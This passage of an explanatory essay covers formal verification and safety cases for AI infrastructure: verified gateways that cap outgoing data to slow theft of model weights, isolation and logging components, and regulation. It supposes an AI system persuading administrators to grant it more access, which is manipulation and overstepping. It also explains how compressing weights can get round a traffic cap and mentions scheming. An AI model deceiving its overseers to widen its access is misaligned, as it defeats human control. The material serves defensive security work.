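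| Number of attempts | Chance of a breach with the ordinary fourth layer | Chance of a breach with the verified layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 2% |

Repeated attempts eventually defeat the ordinary layer, but they can't make a true premise false. Attackers may be able to falsify a premise in other ways, though. If an attacker can bribe a technician to install an unrecorded cable, the 2% figure no longer describes the risk.

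### Where to put the proof

A filter trained on known attacks may miss a new one. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* argues that a proof can rule out many kinds of attack without anyone anticipating the method. This is a reason to verify components that many different attacks would have to get through, such as operating systems, cryptographic libraries, chips and access controls. Engineers can also usually write down the requirements for these components exactly.

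The seL4 kernel is a good example. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes how the kernel's proofs cover the enforcement of access permissions, the separation of information between programs, and the correctness of the compiled code. If an attacker takes over one program, the kernel can keep the damage from spreading, as in DARPA's helicopter test. The Army later applied formal methods to the Polaris MRZR off-road vehicle in another DARPA test, according to the U.S. Army's *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA*.

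*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes several verified components for AI infrastructure. One would limit how much data a computer or AI agent can send to outside networks. Others would enforce boundaries between agents that share a machine, or guarantee that a log of their actions is complete and unaltered.

A verified gateway could limit how much data leaves a data centre. Suppose a model's weights occupy one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB), and the data centre sends its customers a million answers a day. At about 2,000 characters each, the answers come to 2 GB a day, and the gateway could cap all outgoing traffic at that amount. A thief who controlled every computer behind the gateway and used the whole allowance would still need 500 days to send out the weights, assuming there was no other route. This would give the filters and monitors much more time to detect the theft.

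A complete log would address a different weakness. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents missed some runs that had internet access. A verified log could guarantee investigators a record of every run, provided that no run could start without going through the logging system. But the log wouldn't ensure that whoever read it recognised an attack.

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, combines verified and unverified safeguards in a design meant to protect trained models from the most capable nation states. The design divides the system into separate parts that communicate through formally verified protocols. It also uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and restricts physical access to the building.

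RAND considers the technology ready and recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The facilities' limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make them unsuitable for many other uses, such as a consumer chatbot that changes every few weeks.

Keystone, a project with researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, is developing verified software for running language models on behalf of many customers. It has funding from ARIA's cybersecurity call. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes two dangers. An attacker might make the service unavailable, or one customer's data might leak to another when both use the same graphics processor. A proof that customers' data stays isolated would help every customer, but it would have to account for side channels such as the time each query takes.

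Fixed, verified components can also complement safeguards that need frequent changes, such as the guardrails that NIST wants developers to keep updating. A verified program may need a new proof after each update, although AI makes proofs easier to produce, so it makes sense to verify a small gateway that rarely changes and let engineers revise the filters behind it every week. If the gateway's proof covers anything the filters might send, a bad filter update can't raise the gateway's limit on outgoing data.

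None of these components can detect whether an answer will mislead someone. The gateway limits how much text leaves, but 2,000 characters are enough to explain a dangerous procedure or tell a persuasive lie. An AI system might also convince an administrator to grant it more access. Verified access controls would then carry out the order as designed. Requiring two administrators to approve the change would make deception harder, but that is another unverified layer, and the same story might convince both.

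### Putting different kinds of evidence together

Someone deciding whether to run such a system has to weigh proofs about its software alongside tests of its hardware and judgements about its users. A safety case combines them in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

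Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, a specialist in the safety of computer systems, developed Assurance 2.0, a method for writing these arguments. The author divides the main claim into smaller ones until each can be supported directly by evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby want the steps to be deductive wherever possible, so that the main claim must be true if all the smaller ones are. Reviewers can then trace any doubt to a particular premise. Authors should also search for "defeaters", reasons why the argument might be wrong, and either answer them or change the argument.

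A defeater can undermine an argument that relies on the proof about the gateway even though the proof is valid. With a limit of 2 GB a day, at most 730 GB could leave in a year, which is less than the full terabyte of weights, so a developer might conclude that nobody could steal the model over the network in that time. But a thief can round each weight so that it takes half as much storage, often with only a modest loss of quality. The smaller copy would occupy 500 GB and could leave in 250 days.

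Lowering the limit to 1 GB a day would answer this particular defeater, although the service could then send only half as many answers. A revised argument might look like this, with invented figures for the chance that each premise is false:

```
Nobody copies a usable version of the model
out over the network this year
|
+-- 1. The gateway software sends out at most 1 GB a day
|      Evidence: machine-checked proof
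|      Doubt: 0.01%
|
+-- 2. The hardware behaves as the proof assumes
|      Evidence: tests
|      Doubt: 1%
|
+-- 3. No other network connection leads out
|      Evidence: inspection
|      Doubt: 2%
|
+-- 4. A usable copy takes up more than 365 GB
       Evidence: experiments and expert judgement
       Doubt: 5%
```

The chance that at least one premise is false is at least 5%, the largest single doubt, and at most 8.01%, the sum of the doubts. The probability that all four premises are true is therefore between about 92% and 95%. The main claim could still be true if a premise were false, perhaps because nobody tried to steal the model, but the argument would no longer establish it.

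Removing all remaining doubt about the proof would reduce the total only from 8.01% to 8%. Halving the doubt about the size of a usable copy would reduce the total to 5.51%. A developer with money for one more investigation should probably spend it on compression experiments, even though their results would be much less certain than a theorem.

The percentages are judgements, and people may choose them badly. Writing out the argument at least gives a critic something specific to dispute. Someone who knows a better way to compress models can challenge the fourth premise without understanding the gateway's proof.

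Safety cases for AI are still at an early stage. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews existing work to develop reusable patterns of claims, arguments and evidence. Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that conflict with its developers' wishes. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed that case from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Before the review began, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind had to clarify what the main claim was intended to mean.

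That case relies on tests of the model's abilities. A proof could support those tests, for example by showing that the model can't alter their records. It couldn't replace them, because nobody has a formal definition of scheming that a verifier could check against a large network.

### What the law asks for

The main laws on advanced AI require developers to disclose how they manage risk, and none requires a mathematical proof. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

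The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to calling for a safety case. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose the most serious risks, developers who sign agree to explain in detail why those risks are acceptable and to describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer could include a proof and list the failure of any of its premises among those conditions, but test results and expert judgement are also allowed.

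The people who judge this evidence need some independence from the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues against the current system, in which claims about AI safety still rely entirely on evaluations by AI developers or by vendors they choose. It proposes a clearinghouse to provide accreditation, funding and independence.

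Machine-checked proofs could make part of a regulator's job easier. If a developer handed over the gateway's code, specification and proof, the regulator could check the proof by computer without having to trust the developer or the AI system that found it. But the regulator would still have to send someone to look for cables that bypass the gateway, and ask an expert how small a usable copy of the model could be.
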